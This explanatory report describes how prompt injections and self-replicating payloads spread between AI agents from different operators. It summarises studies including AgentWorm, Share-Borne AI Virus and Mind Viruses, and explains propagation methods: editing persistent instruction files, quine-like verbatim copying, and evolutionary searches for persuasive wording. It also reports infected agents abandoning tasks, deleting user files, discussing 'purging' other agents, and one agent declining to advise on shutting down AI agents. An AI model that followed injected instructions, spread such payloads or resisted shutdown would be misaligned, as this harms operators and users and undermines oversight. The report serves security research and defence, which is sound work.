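# How attacks spread among AI agents built and run by different parties

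## What is an open agent ecosystem, and what can spread through it?

An open agent ecosystem is a group of interacting AI agents that are built by several companies and run by many different people and firms, with no single owner. The agents exchange messages, download add-ons from common marketplaces and read each other's posts. These ecosystems are recent. The most widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools dates from November 2024, and the main standard for connecting agents to each other dates from April 2025. Text that an attacker gets into one agent may spread to agents that belong to somebody else, much as a worm can copy itself from machine to machine across a computer network.

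### One request, several owners

A driver whose car has begun to rattle might ask a digital assistant to get a quote from a garage. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can only answer on its own, but it becomes part of an *agent* when somebody connects it to tools, memory and standing instructions so that it can also act, such as by searching, writing emails, booking and paying. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more strictly as a system built on a language model that perceives its surroundings, keeps track of its state over many turns, carries out plans towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. The software around the model that supplies the tools, files, memory and schedule is called the *harness*.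 OpenClaw is a harness that many people use for personal assistants.

A *developer* builds the model or the agent software. An *operator* runs a particular agent and is responsible for its accounts, data and permissions. Here the driver is the assistant's operator, since the assistant writes from the driver's mailbox and pays with the driver's card. The garage operates its own agent, which may run on another company's model inside another harness.

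The A2A Project's documentation page *A2A and MCP* also uses a repair shop as its example. The shop's agent asks the customer for a video of the noise, consults a diagnostic scanner and a repair manual, and then asks a parts supplier's agent whether it has the part in stock. By then, one request has reached agents run by three operators, and the text that the supplier's agent reads may well include words from the first conversation.

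### Where agents meet

An *interoperability protocol* is a shared standard that agents use to find and message each other or to call tools. Developers may have to write n × m custom connections to link n models to m outside services, but a shared standard brings the number down towards n + m, as the Japanese technology site @IT explains in *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*. It also helps attackers, because they have only one format to learn.

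The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting an agent to its tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). A program that offers tools over MCP is called an MCP server. It sends the agent a list of its tools with plain-language descriptions, the model picks one, the harness sends the call, and the result comes back as text for the model to read. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, made every request self-contained, so servers no longer have to keep track of sessions, and tightened the rules on authorisation. The announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the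 main software kits. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of running agents, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but @IT also cites a Linux Foundation count of more than 10,000 public MCP servers as early as December 2025.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers communication between agents. It standardises four kinds of object, which *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes for developers. The garage publishes an *agent card*, a file at a fixed address on its website that lists what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The driver's assistant reads the card and sends a *message*, which may contain text, files, links or structured data. The garage's agent opens a *task* with its own number and moves it through set states, such as working, waiting for input or completed. It then returns the quote as an *artifact*, the protocol's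 word for what a task produces. A2A assumes that neither agent can see the other's model, memory, tools or plans.

A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August. The foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), lists over 150 supporting organisations and several live uses. On Huawei's mobile platform, for example, the built-in assistant can hand tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. But organisations can support the protocol without using it, and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

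A single agent can use both standards. The garage's agent receives a request over A2A and calls its scanner over MCP, so text can come in through one and go out through the other.

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. A *skill* is a downloadable package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent. An open format for skills is now one of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects*, as is A2A. Operators get skills from marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw. A skill is an unusually direct way to attack an agent because the agent is meant to follow the text in any skill it loads.

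On social platforms for agents, a post reaches whichever agents happen to read it, whereas a sender on A2A picks a recipient. Moltbook, which opened in early 2026, is a forum where agents post and reply to one another. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) points out that one bot's output there becomes another bot's input.

### Instructions and data in one stream

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an email that gets an assistant to look for its user's bank statements and share them with the attacker. A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse.

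A jailbreak typically comes from the user, who wants something the developer forbids, while a prompt injection comes from a third party who wants something the operator would forbid. An injected instruction might, for example, tell an agent to email someone a bank statement. This is an ordinary task that safety training gives a model no general reason to refuse, and it is wrong here only because of who asked. Chu therefore places jailbreaks at the level of the model and prompt injection at the level where an agent uses its tools. An attacker can combine the two, but a model that withstands jailbreaks may still be very vulnerable to injection.

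The weakness comes from the way a model takes in text. A well-written database program keeps commands separate from data, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the program stores it as a name and doesn't run it. A model has no separate channel for commands. The harness joins the operator's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, the tool results and the garage's reply into one long sequence, and the model computes its next words from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. OpenAI calls its work on this the Instruction Hierarchy. But the model learns this weighting in training, and nothing in its design guarantees that the weighting will hold. In November 2025, OpenAI still called this a "hard, open problem".

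In the notes to its sample code, the A2A Project advises developers to treat everything from an outside agent as untrusted input, including its agent card, messages and task statuses. This advice is clear for ordinary code but harder to apply to a model, which receives the label "untrusted" as more text in the same input.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt that more training can be enough to protect agents, because much of what misleads an agent is not an instruction. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the claim is true, the assistant should act on it. A defence that stops the assistant from relying on the contents of emails will block honest requests as well as fraudulent ones.

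To test this, they built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the assistant had some authority to act, for instance that company policy had already authorised it to send acknowledgements. In the other, the sender said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors could not tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result follows partly from the design, because the detectors were given only the email and not what the user had allowed. But that is the limit being tested, since the email alone does not settle whether it is an attack.

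Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave the emails to a model whose user had asked only for something like a summary. The model, Llama 3.3 70B, sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the claim of authority and 49.8% without it. SecAlign, a version of the same model specially trained to resist injection, replied even more often, in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases. The false claim therefore added only three or four percentage points, and most of the failures came from the models doing more than their user had asked. Both are open models, closely related and well behind the strongest of 2026. The researchers also found that an automated attacker that kept adjusting the context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that fixed attacks had beaten less than 1% of the time, so resistance to fixed attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

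They also argue informally that no fixed rule can be a complete defence. An attacker can always supply a context in which the forbidden action looks legitimate, and tightening the rule to exclude that context will also block some requests that really are legitimate. The argument assumes that the agent cannot check the attacker's claim, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that can ask the department head, though asking takes time. Checking is harder between agents with different operators, because the driver's assistant has no department head to call at the garage.

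### What can pass from agent to agent

Suppose the garage's reply contains text from an attacker, such as an instruction to send the driver's contacts to a certain address and include the same text in future messages. The text or code that an attacker tries to place in an agent and have it pass on is the *payload*. An agent that has taken up a payload and will pass it on without further help from the attacker is an *infected agent*, and each transmission to a new agent is a *hop*.

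The text may instead plant a false belief or goal. It might claim that a certain brand of brake pad is under recall, or lead the assistant to favour one supplier from now on. The text need not contain a command, so a filter that looks only for commands can miss it. The assistant can then spread the claim by repeating it to other agents as fact. Tran describes how one person could use a fleet of agents, some of them hijacked, to repeat a story on a forum until many independent agents seem to have reached the same view.

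The reply may also simply be wrong. Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, describes an agent that calls a tool and, without any warning, gets its answer from an outdated version that someone left running after releasing a newer one. An outdated price can pass from agent to agent as easily as a deliberately false one.

This report covers malicious instructions and planted beliefs or goals. It excludes honest errors because nobody designs them to spread, whereas an attacker can watch which wording agents copy and revise it. This distinction is easier for an outside observer to draw than for an agent in the ecosystem. An agent that receives a false price cannot tell from the message whether the sender lied, was deceived or made a mistake.

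### What changes without a single owner

Many firms run several agents in sequence, such as one that plans, one that searches and one that writes the report. If a poisoned web page gets an instruction into such a pipeline, the firm can in principle read every agent's logs, change all the agents at once and shut them all down. Nobody can do any of these things across an entire open ecosystem.

If the driver's assistant starts to behave oddly, the driver can look up the garage's message, but not what the garage's agent read before writing it. The second part of the developers' guide, Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), describes the same gap as an engineering problem: a request can cross from A2A into an agent that calls MCP servers through a gateway, and each layer keeps its own records. Task numbers help to match the records, provided the garage and the supplier hand theirs over. A single organisation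 that owns all the agents can keep joint logs, but it still has to set them up. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, tested agents at Google, JP Morgan Chase, Rapid7 and other large organisations and demonstrated attacks in which one internal agent passes a malicious instruction to the next. According to an article on the French site Developpez, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, such attacks are hard to detect because each protocol protects only its own entry point and nobody monitors what passes between protocols.

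Repairs do not reach everyone either. The A2A project maintains software kits in six languages, and the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the standard did. MCP's maintainers promise to keep retired features working for at least twelve months, which gives operators time to adapt but also keeps old behaviour in use. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

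Software also changes without anyone intending it. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that an MCP server on an administrator's workstation, configured to run one fixed release, had run with 15 different sets of underlying packages in five weeks. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that for 23 of the 35 servers Corelight reviewed, the recommended installation would fetch such packages from a public registry, either at every launch or at every new install or build. Two operators who believe they run the same version may therefore be running different code, and a tester may have examined code that neither of them runs.

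No single organisation can switch off all the agents in an open ecosystem. The Agentic AI Foundation, which had more than 250 members by August 2026 according to Axios's *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), looks after the standards but does not run the agents that use them. Anyone may adopt MCP or A2A without a licence or a certificate. In September 2026 OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched agent platforms for businesses within two weeks of each other. AI Central's newsletter essay *Ungovernable By Definition* describes the three as sharing MCP and almost nothing else, with different chips, models, markets and rules governing their data. OpenAI can stop an agent that runs on its own servers, but it cannot stop a garage's agent that runs on Alibaba's.

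Each party can stop only part of the agent population. A marketplace can remove a skill, a forum can close, a model developer can cut off a customer, and the driver can turn off the assistant. None of these actions affects copies of a payload that have already reached another operator's agents.

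## How does a message to one agent become an infection in another operator's agent?

A hostile reply from the garage spreads only if the driver's assistant completes a cycle. The assistant reads the text (exposure), treats it as something to act on (acceptance), saves it somewhere that outlasts the conversation (storage), follows its instructions (execution) and puts a working copy where another agent will read it (re-emission). The cycle starts again when the next agent reads that copy. An attack that stops before re-emission can still do damage once, for example by getting the assistant to send the driver's contacts to an attacker, but no other agent sees the text.

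An agent that completes this cycle has made one copy. That doesn't show that the attack can keep spreading, which requires the copy to capture a second agent and that agent's copy to capture a third. Some of the best-known findings concern only the first copy.

### Morris II and the mailbox

Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built an early example in 2024 and named it Morris II, after the worm that caused havoc on the internet in 1988. In their paper's abstract, which Schneier reprints in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, they call it the first worm designed to target generative AI ecosystems.

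The worm targeted email assistants that use *retrieval-augmented generation*. Before drafting a reply, such an assistant searches the stored mail for related messages and gives them to the model as background. IBM's *Investigadores desarrollan un "gusano" malicioso de IA dirigido a sistemas de IA* describes how researchers sent an email containing a self-copying prompt, which the assistant stored with the rest of the mail. When a later search retrieved that email as background for a reply, the model followed the prompt and sent out private data from the mailbox with a new copy of the prompt. The recipient's assistant could then store that reply.

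The assistant saved every email, whether or not anyone trusted the sender. The worm's weak point was the search, because a stored prompt does nothing until a new email causes the assistant to retrieve it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentWorm* that the spread stops once the poisoned email no longer turns up in the results, and they class Morris II as a single-hop attack. They have an interest in the contrast, because they present their own worm as the first to replicate in a widely used agent system. The Morris II team tested their worm in a controlled environment with ChatGPT, Gemini and the open model LLaVA, but not on any publicly available email assistant.

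### A worm in the instruction file

Zhang and colleagues attacked an agent's standing instructions instead of its mailbox. OpenClaw keeps an agent's working rules in a *persistent instruction file*, a text file that the agent can edit. It loads this file into the model's instructions at every start without checking who wrote each line. An attacker who gets a sentence into the file has the same authority over the agent as its operator from then on.

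For their tests, the researchers ran several copies of an unmodified March 2026 release of OpenClaw on one private machine. Each agent had its own files and settings, and a relay replaced the group chats where such agents normally communicate. An infected agent could spread the payload by posting a link to the attacker's web page, recommending a malicious skill, or sending the payload itself as a message. One type of payload collected information about the host computer, another wasted the computer's resources, and a third fetched new instructions from an address the attacker controlled.

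The researchers tried all nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials, and reset everything before each trial. They scripted the infection of the first agent, the attacker's pages and skills, and the test prompts, but did not intervene in what the agents did after that. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, and in 40% to 84% depending on the model. The five models were Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. The researchers did not test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

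Agents were exposed just by being ordinary members of a shared chat. An operator can break the cycle at this point by letting an agent read messages only from known parties. But the driver's assistant doesn't know the garage when it first contacts it, so this restriction would prevent it from getting a quote.

Agents accepted the infection while talking with an infected agent. In a sample exchange from the paper, an infected agent welcomes a newcomer and asks it to add some set-up steps to its instruction file. In its written reasoning, the newcomer treats this as routine configuration, and less than two minutes after the first message it makes the same request of the next arrival. An agent can break the cycle by refusing, but it has to refuse every time. In the trials, an infected agent could make three attempts of up to eight turns each, although nothing in an open ecosystem would limit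 an attacker to three. Averaged over the five models, the first attempt succeeded in about 46% of trials, and the retries raised this to 63%.

The researchers measured storage by looking for the payload in the instruction file after the conversation. In 23% of trials it was not there, often because the model had refused to edit the file. In a separate set of 90 trials, the payload was still in the file after five restarts every time. An operator can delete it by hand, but only if they notice it. In the paper's defence tests, running the agent's tools in a disposable container kept the edit from reaching the real file.

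Attack instructions can also persist in an agent's memory, as in ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that researchers at the security company Radware published in January 2026. According to El lado del mal's *ZombieAgent* (2026), an email or shared file could bring in the instructions, ChatGPT would save them as a memory, and its Gmail connection could then send the attack to other people. Radware published the attack only after the flaws were fixed. The article describes parts from which an attacker could assemble a worm, but it reports no chain of infected accounts.

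### When does an agent count as infected?

Zhang and colleagues call an agent infected only if it passes three tests. To test storage, they checked the agent's instruction file for the payload. To test execution, they restarted the agent and looked on the computer for a file that the payload leaves behind when it runs. To test re-emission, they gave the agent a harmless prompt in a new channel and checked whether its answer included the payload. On average over the five models, 77% of trials passed the storage test, 69% the execution test and 73% the re-emission test, and 63% passed all three.

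More agents passed on the payload than executed it, because the attack made two entries in the instruction file. One took effect at start-up and the other whenever the agent posted in a shared channel. A model that refused to run the harmful command could therefore still pass it on. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers, and because of them, 63% is somewhat too low as a measure of spread. Blocking harmful commands protects an operator's own computer but does little to protect other operators' agents.

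The 63% is also easy to overrate because the third test ended when the agent posted the payload, without requiring another agent to take it up. Each of the 2,250 trials therefore tested only whether one victim would become a source of infection.

### OpenAI's self-copying injections

OpenAI reported a finding of the same limited kind on 25 September 2026, in a post called *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. The finding came from GPT-Red, an internal model that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections by pitting it against a group of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist and finish their original task.

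Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. Each of these attacks compromised one agent and did not spread to others.

The injections in the September post also had to make the model repeat them in an output that others could see, according to OpenAI, as quoted in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. Hidden text in the email demanded an answer in Spanish. The user's assistant answered in Spanish and quoted the whole email, including the hidden text. In another example, a false system warning in a dataset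 led an agent to delete a report and then copy the attack into a file. In the third, a series of messages on the workplace chat service Slack drew an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

OpenAI calls the Slack example a "multi-hop" attack, but the hops are messages that a single agent read in turn. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, notes that all the published examples show one agent reproducing an injection, not a chain of agents. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. In the email example, the reply goes back to the address the injection came from. It reaches a new agent only if the thread includes somebody else or somebody forwards the reply, and that agent would still have to accept the hidden text from inside a quotation.

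The models were also not OpenAI's newest. The email and file examples used research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack example used GPT-5.5. OpenAI found the problem in June 2026 while training GPT-5.6, and it now trains future models to resist self-copying attacks. Help Net Security reports a 0.05% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure doesn't establish how well the model resists injections hidden in emails and files that the user has asked it to read.

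### From one copy to a chain

To see whether infections would continue, Zhang and colleagues started 90 separate chains of agents and followed each for at most five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops with the skill, 4.1 with the web link, and 3.0 when agents sent the payload as a message. The averages could have been higher without the five-hop cap.

An agent that posts a link or recommends a skill points its victim to a fixed copy of the payload, which stays the same at every hop. An agent that sends the payload as a message has to write it out again, and its model changes the wording. Over successive hops, these changes turned firm instructions into suggestions, and each hop succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 86% for the link. The longer chains therefore depended on a copy stored outside the infected agents. If the attacker's web page disappears, an infected agent can keep posting the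 link, but it won't infect anybody.

These chains are evidence that the attack can spread beyond one copy under conditions favourable to it. They appear to have run on Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the most compliant of the five. The simulated chats contained little besides the attack, whereas a real group chat has many other messages, as well as people who may notice a strange request. Zhang and colleagues expect attacks to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop in the real world.

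The researchers also tried the attack on Hermes, a harness that Nous Research developed separately from OpenClaw. It succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, all on Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the similar route on OpenClaw. They first had to rewrite the attack because Hermes scans skills before installing them, and its scanner blocked the original payloads every time. Hermes also loads the full text of a skill only when a task calls for it, which gives the payload fewer chances to run.

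So the method works on more than one harness. But the test did not include a payload spreading from an OpenClaw agent to a Hermes agent, and Hermes's scanner would have rejected the skill that spread among OpenClaw agents. An attack that spreads between the two harnesses needs a payload that works on both.

### Documents as carriers

An attack can spread between two assistants that have no connection to each other if their users share files. Håkon Måløy, a security researcher, demonstrated this with Microsoft's Copilot for Word. An attacker hides instructions in a document so that a human reader can't see them. When somebody uses the document as a source for a new file, Copilot may follow the instructions and copy them into that file. According to Måløy, quoted in Willison (2026), the new file can then infect others without the original. The file stores the instructions, so the attack doesn't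 require Copilot to remember anything.

Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026 and that two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published after 144 days without a fix, but withheld the payload text. This is stronger evidence that a commercial product will copy a payload than a simulation would be. However, Joos gives no success rate, and each further hop requires a person to reuse an infected file.

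*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), by researchers at the University of Cambridge, the CISPA Helmholtz Center and elsewhere, measures how far an attack can spread through documents. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and private settings, such as a software team or a group planning a party, with 3 to 12 people in each. Each person had an OpenClaw assistant with its own files and memory. The assistants could not message each other and acted only when their users asked them to read, write or edit something. For example, one person might ask their assistant to summarise a report and later to write a handover note, which a colleague's assistant would then read. This setup closely resembles agents run by separate operators, except that the researchers fixed the users' requests in advance and no simulated user ever questioned a document.

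Each run began with one poisoned document. An assistant that read it could save the attacker's goal in its memory and write it into a later, unrelated document. The goals ranged from preferring a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running software the attacker chose. An assistant counted as goal-infected if it kept the goal in memory, and as fully infected if it also kept enough of the instructions to pass the attack on. Unlike AgentWorm, *Share-Borne AI Virus* does not require execution in its definition of infection.

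The paper counts infection from the attacker's document as hop 1, so the first transmission between assistants is hop 2. The table gives the paper's results for the 36 settings, each run twice per model.

| Model | Assistants goal-infected | Assistants fully infected | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
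| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

For every model, more than half of the runs got from one assistant to another. To describe what happens after that, the researchers assume that a chain which has reached one hop has a constant probability *p* of reaching the next. The share of runs that reach at least hop *h* is then

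S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1).

For GPT-5.6 Luna, *p* was 0.71, so about half of the remaining chains ended every two hops. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was 0.98. Many chains were still going when the simulations stopped, so the researchers had to correct for the length of the runs. This happened in 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its estimate is informative about the hops that happened but assumes that later hops would be similar.

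Larger simulations gave some support for that assumption. With 30 assistants and three poisoned documents at the start, the attack spread to 60–80% of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% on the two most susceptible models, and the longest chains reached hop 8. Assistants infected early in a run infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. But 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most active fifth caused 69% of transmissions.

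The spread was limited mainly by how often assistants encountered infected documents. An assistant that read one adopted the goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read contained it. A single widely read document could still cause many infections. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Including the later infections that those caused, it accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Clearing one assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have opened the same document again.

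In the main experiments, an infected assistant had to remember only the goal and an instruction to send new documents to the attacker's server, which returned each one with a fresh copy of the payload inside. The researchers chose this design because assistants that work from memory alone summarise and paraphrase the payload, which weakens the attack at every hop. They argue that the assistant still replicates the attack, because it writes the goal into its draft, contacts the server and checks what comes back.

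The assistant decides to copy the payload, but the server prevents the drift that shortened AgentWorm's chains of messages. If infection requires agents to pass a payload on without further help from the attacker, chains that rely on the server do not fully qualify. The server is also a weakness for the attacker. An operator who lets an assistant contact only approved addresses stops it from adding unaltered copies of the payload to its documents, and if the server goes offline, no infected assistant can add them. Documents already in circulation would still carry the payload.

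An attacker also has to find wording that works. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an AI agent under human supervision to revise the attack for each model on 12 practice settings, then froze the text before the real tests. The search took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four models. OpenAI has trained every release from GPT-5.3 on with GPT-Red's attacks, so Luna had presumably been trained on many injections. The researchers gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about 20% of runs were reaching hop 2. They expect stronger models to make such attacks more expensive but not impossible. The attack had done similarly poorly against Luna at a comparable stage of the search, which supports this view, but Luna is a single case.

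Every assistant in a run also used the same model, and the attack text had been tuned to that model. The experiments therefore do not show whether text tuned to Luna could pass through an assistant that runs on DeepSeek and still infect the next one.

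## Do self-copying ideas survive many hops between agents?

The longest chains in AgentWorm and *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on a copy of the payload stored outside the agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied chains without such a copy in *Mind Viruses*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic. They define a *mind virus* as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. An infected agent has to persuade the next one openly, through messages that the next agent can read and reject.

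### A team of six coding agents

In the first of two settings, six agents shared an isolated computer, took programming tasks from a common queue and could send each other private messages. The researchers wrote an idea into one agent's instructions, along with a drive to spread it, and limited that agent to messaging. Each agent had 30 turns. In one layout, the infected agent could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest, so the other four could receive the idea only from an agent that had already adopted it.

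The two mostly benign ideas were that whales deserve protection and that AI systems do. The harmful ideas were that AI should dominate humans and that a particular country (America, China or Germany, in separate versions) should dominate the world.

As in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers used AI to search for wording that other agents would adopt. In each round, Kimi K2.5, an open model, rewrote a pool of candidate texts. The researchers tried each new text on four teams and started the next round from the texts that agents adopted most readily. A search typically ran for nine rounds. They ran searches for all the ideas on Gemini 3 Flash, but only for the benign ones on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the harmful ones always failed there. The researchers chose these two models because both were fast and relatively easy to infect, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest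 models.

At the end of a run, each agent was warned that its context was about to be wiped and given one last turn to save what mattered to it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored a 3, meaning the agent itself was clearly advocating the idea. The researchers had also tried judging the agents' messages, but agents sometimes professed an idea to another agent without adopting it.

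The benign ideas spread on both models, but the harmful ones generally spread only on Gemini. The judge's scoring rules differed from idea to idea, but they probably don't explain this gap, because the rules for the benign idea about whales were, if anything, stricter than those for the harmful idea of AI supremacy. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1, and it needed arguments or projects of its own to score 3. An agent could score 3 for AI supremacy by writing text that spread the idea.

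The judge can also miss an infection. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 finished the AI welfare runs without writing to their memory files, and Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited ability. A judge that reads only the memory file can't distinguish limited ability from resistance.

When the infected agent could reach only one other, few agents adopted any given idea, because it usually failed at the second hop. The payloads had evolved in the other layout, where the first agent can do most of the persuading itself, so the search had done little to select for payloads that made converts persuasive.

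Some teams that adopted an idea changed what they were working on. One team of Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. Gemini agents infected with an AI supremacy creed abandoned their tasks and wrote programs to copy it into other files. In one of 20 trials, they also sent a command to the management service of the cloud machine they were running on. Agents often discussed how to convert or "purge" colleagues that had not joined, even when neither agent in the conversation was the original source.

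### A chain of brief meetings

In a team, the first agent can keep pressuring the others for the whole run. The researchers' second setting, the *virus chain*, removes that advantage. Two agents meet, take ten turns each and then separate. The researchers erase an infected agent's conversation before it meets another agent, so it keeps only its files. Each agent has its own isolated computer with a memory file and a persistent instruction file. The instruction file normally starts with OpenClaw's default text, but the first agent's contains only the payload.

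After each meeting, a judge model checks whether the new agent's files contain both the payload's content and directions likely to make the agent spread it later. If the judge wrongly counts an agent as infected, that agent will usually fail to infect the next one, so the judge's mistakes alone are unlikely to produce a long chain.

Infected agents could soon become too numerous to simulate, so the researchers fixed the number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of these meetings that produce an infection is an estimate of *p*, the probability that an infected agent infects the next agent it meets. If it meets *k* uninfected agents, it infects *k* × *p* of them on average. The infection therefore tends to grow when

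k > 1/p.

If half of the meetings lead to infection, for example, each infected agent has to meet more than two others for the idea to keep spreading. This assumes that *p*, the chance that a meeting leads to infection, stays the same from hop to hop, which may not be true if agents change the message as they retell it.

### How retelling changes an idea

Papadopoulos and colleagues followed beliefs for up to ten hops and measured their spread and content separately. To measure spread, they counted any agent whose files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if the original belief was gone. To measure content, they asked infected agents questions designed to bring out the belief. When asked for tips on shutting down a group of outdated AI agents, one agent infected with a belief about AI welfare said it wasn't the right mind to advise on this.

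The payloads from the coding teams did badly in the chain. The AI supremacy and German dominance payloads infected no agents, and the whale payload struggled to get past a few hops. The other three lasted all ten hops, but the agents' answers contained little of the original belief, and tended to contain less as the chain went on.

The researchers then repeated the search on two-hop chains and rewarded payloads whose belief survived. Some of the new payloads kept their content mostly intact over many hops. Others kept it over two hops but lost it over longer chains, though they still infected agents just as often. For example, a call for AI rights turned into a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind. A claim that agents depend on American technology turned into an observation about the processor and operating system they were running on, which would not have helped an attacker who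 wanted to promote American dominance.

Part of the change came from agents rewording the belief, as in AgentWorm, often into a form more acceptable to them. They also tended not to overwrite their default instructions, and instead combined the belief with OpenClaw's advice to be helpful and resourceful.

A hidden bias seems to fade differently from an open belief. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent towards a concept by giving it text with no apparent connection to that concept. The bias spread through a network of six agents, in two different layouts, and became weaker but did not disappear. Its content stayed the same, unlike that of the open beliefs, which changed as they spread.

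The search in *Mind Viruses* found payloads that reduced the drift by demanding that agents copy at least part of the text word for word. The researchers compare such payloads to a *quine*, a computer program that prints its own source code. Gemini often replaced its instruction file with the whole payload. Haiku did this less readily, so payloads for Haiku survived in additional files that the agents shared unchanged.

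### Payloads that demand an action

The researchers also evolved four payloads with instructions to perform an action and copy the payload exactly. The actions are creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency, secretly adding a tag to a programmer's files, running an install script from an unknown source, and deleting the user's files. All four payloads spread on both Haiku and Gemini, and after a small drop at the second hop, the infection rate stayed roughly constant.

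In a longer test, the researchers ran 20 meetings at each of 20 hops and erased everything except the instruction file between hops. All four payloads reached the last hop. Most surviving copies of the deletion and tagging payloads were identical to the originals, but copies of the other two had accumulated changes. When the researchers tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, some infected more agents than the text they came from. Natural selection would produce this result, since only successful versions go on to the next hop. But with 50 meetings, a rate near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so part of the improvement may be luck.

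The deletion payload complicates the finding that harmful content spreads less, because it spread on Haiku, where no harmful belief did in either setting. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes a run in which Haiku agents deleted a home directory containing passwords and a programming project, although their default instructions were to treat the user's files with respect. The payload had presented the deletion as routine tidying, and a destructive action can be easier to disguise this way than a belief in AI supremacy. Disguise doesn't always work, however, and a payload for stealing secrets failed completely on Haiku after several attempts.

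### Where the agent stores the payload

What happened at the next meeting depended heavily on whether an agent that accepted an action payload saved it in its instruction file or somewhere else.

| Where the infected agent held the payload | Next agent infected | Failed because of the infected agent | Failed because of the next agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
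| Instruction file, after infection by another agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that held the payload in another file mostly failed because they did not try to spread it. Unlike the instruction file, another file has no effect until the agent opens it and decides its text still matters. When these agents did try, they succeeded about 55% of the time (17 out of every 31 attempts), compared with 71% for agents that had caught the infection and held it in their instruction file. By the rule *k* > 1/*p*, an agent with the payload in its instruction file has to meet at least two others for the infection to grow, and one with the payload elsewhere has to meet at least six.

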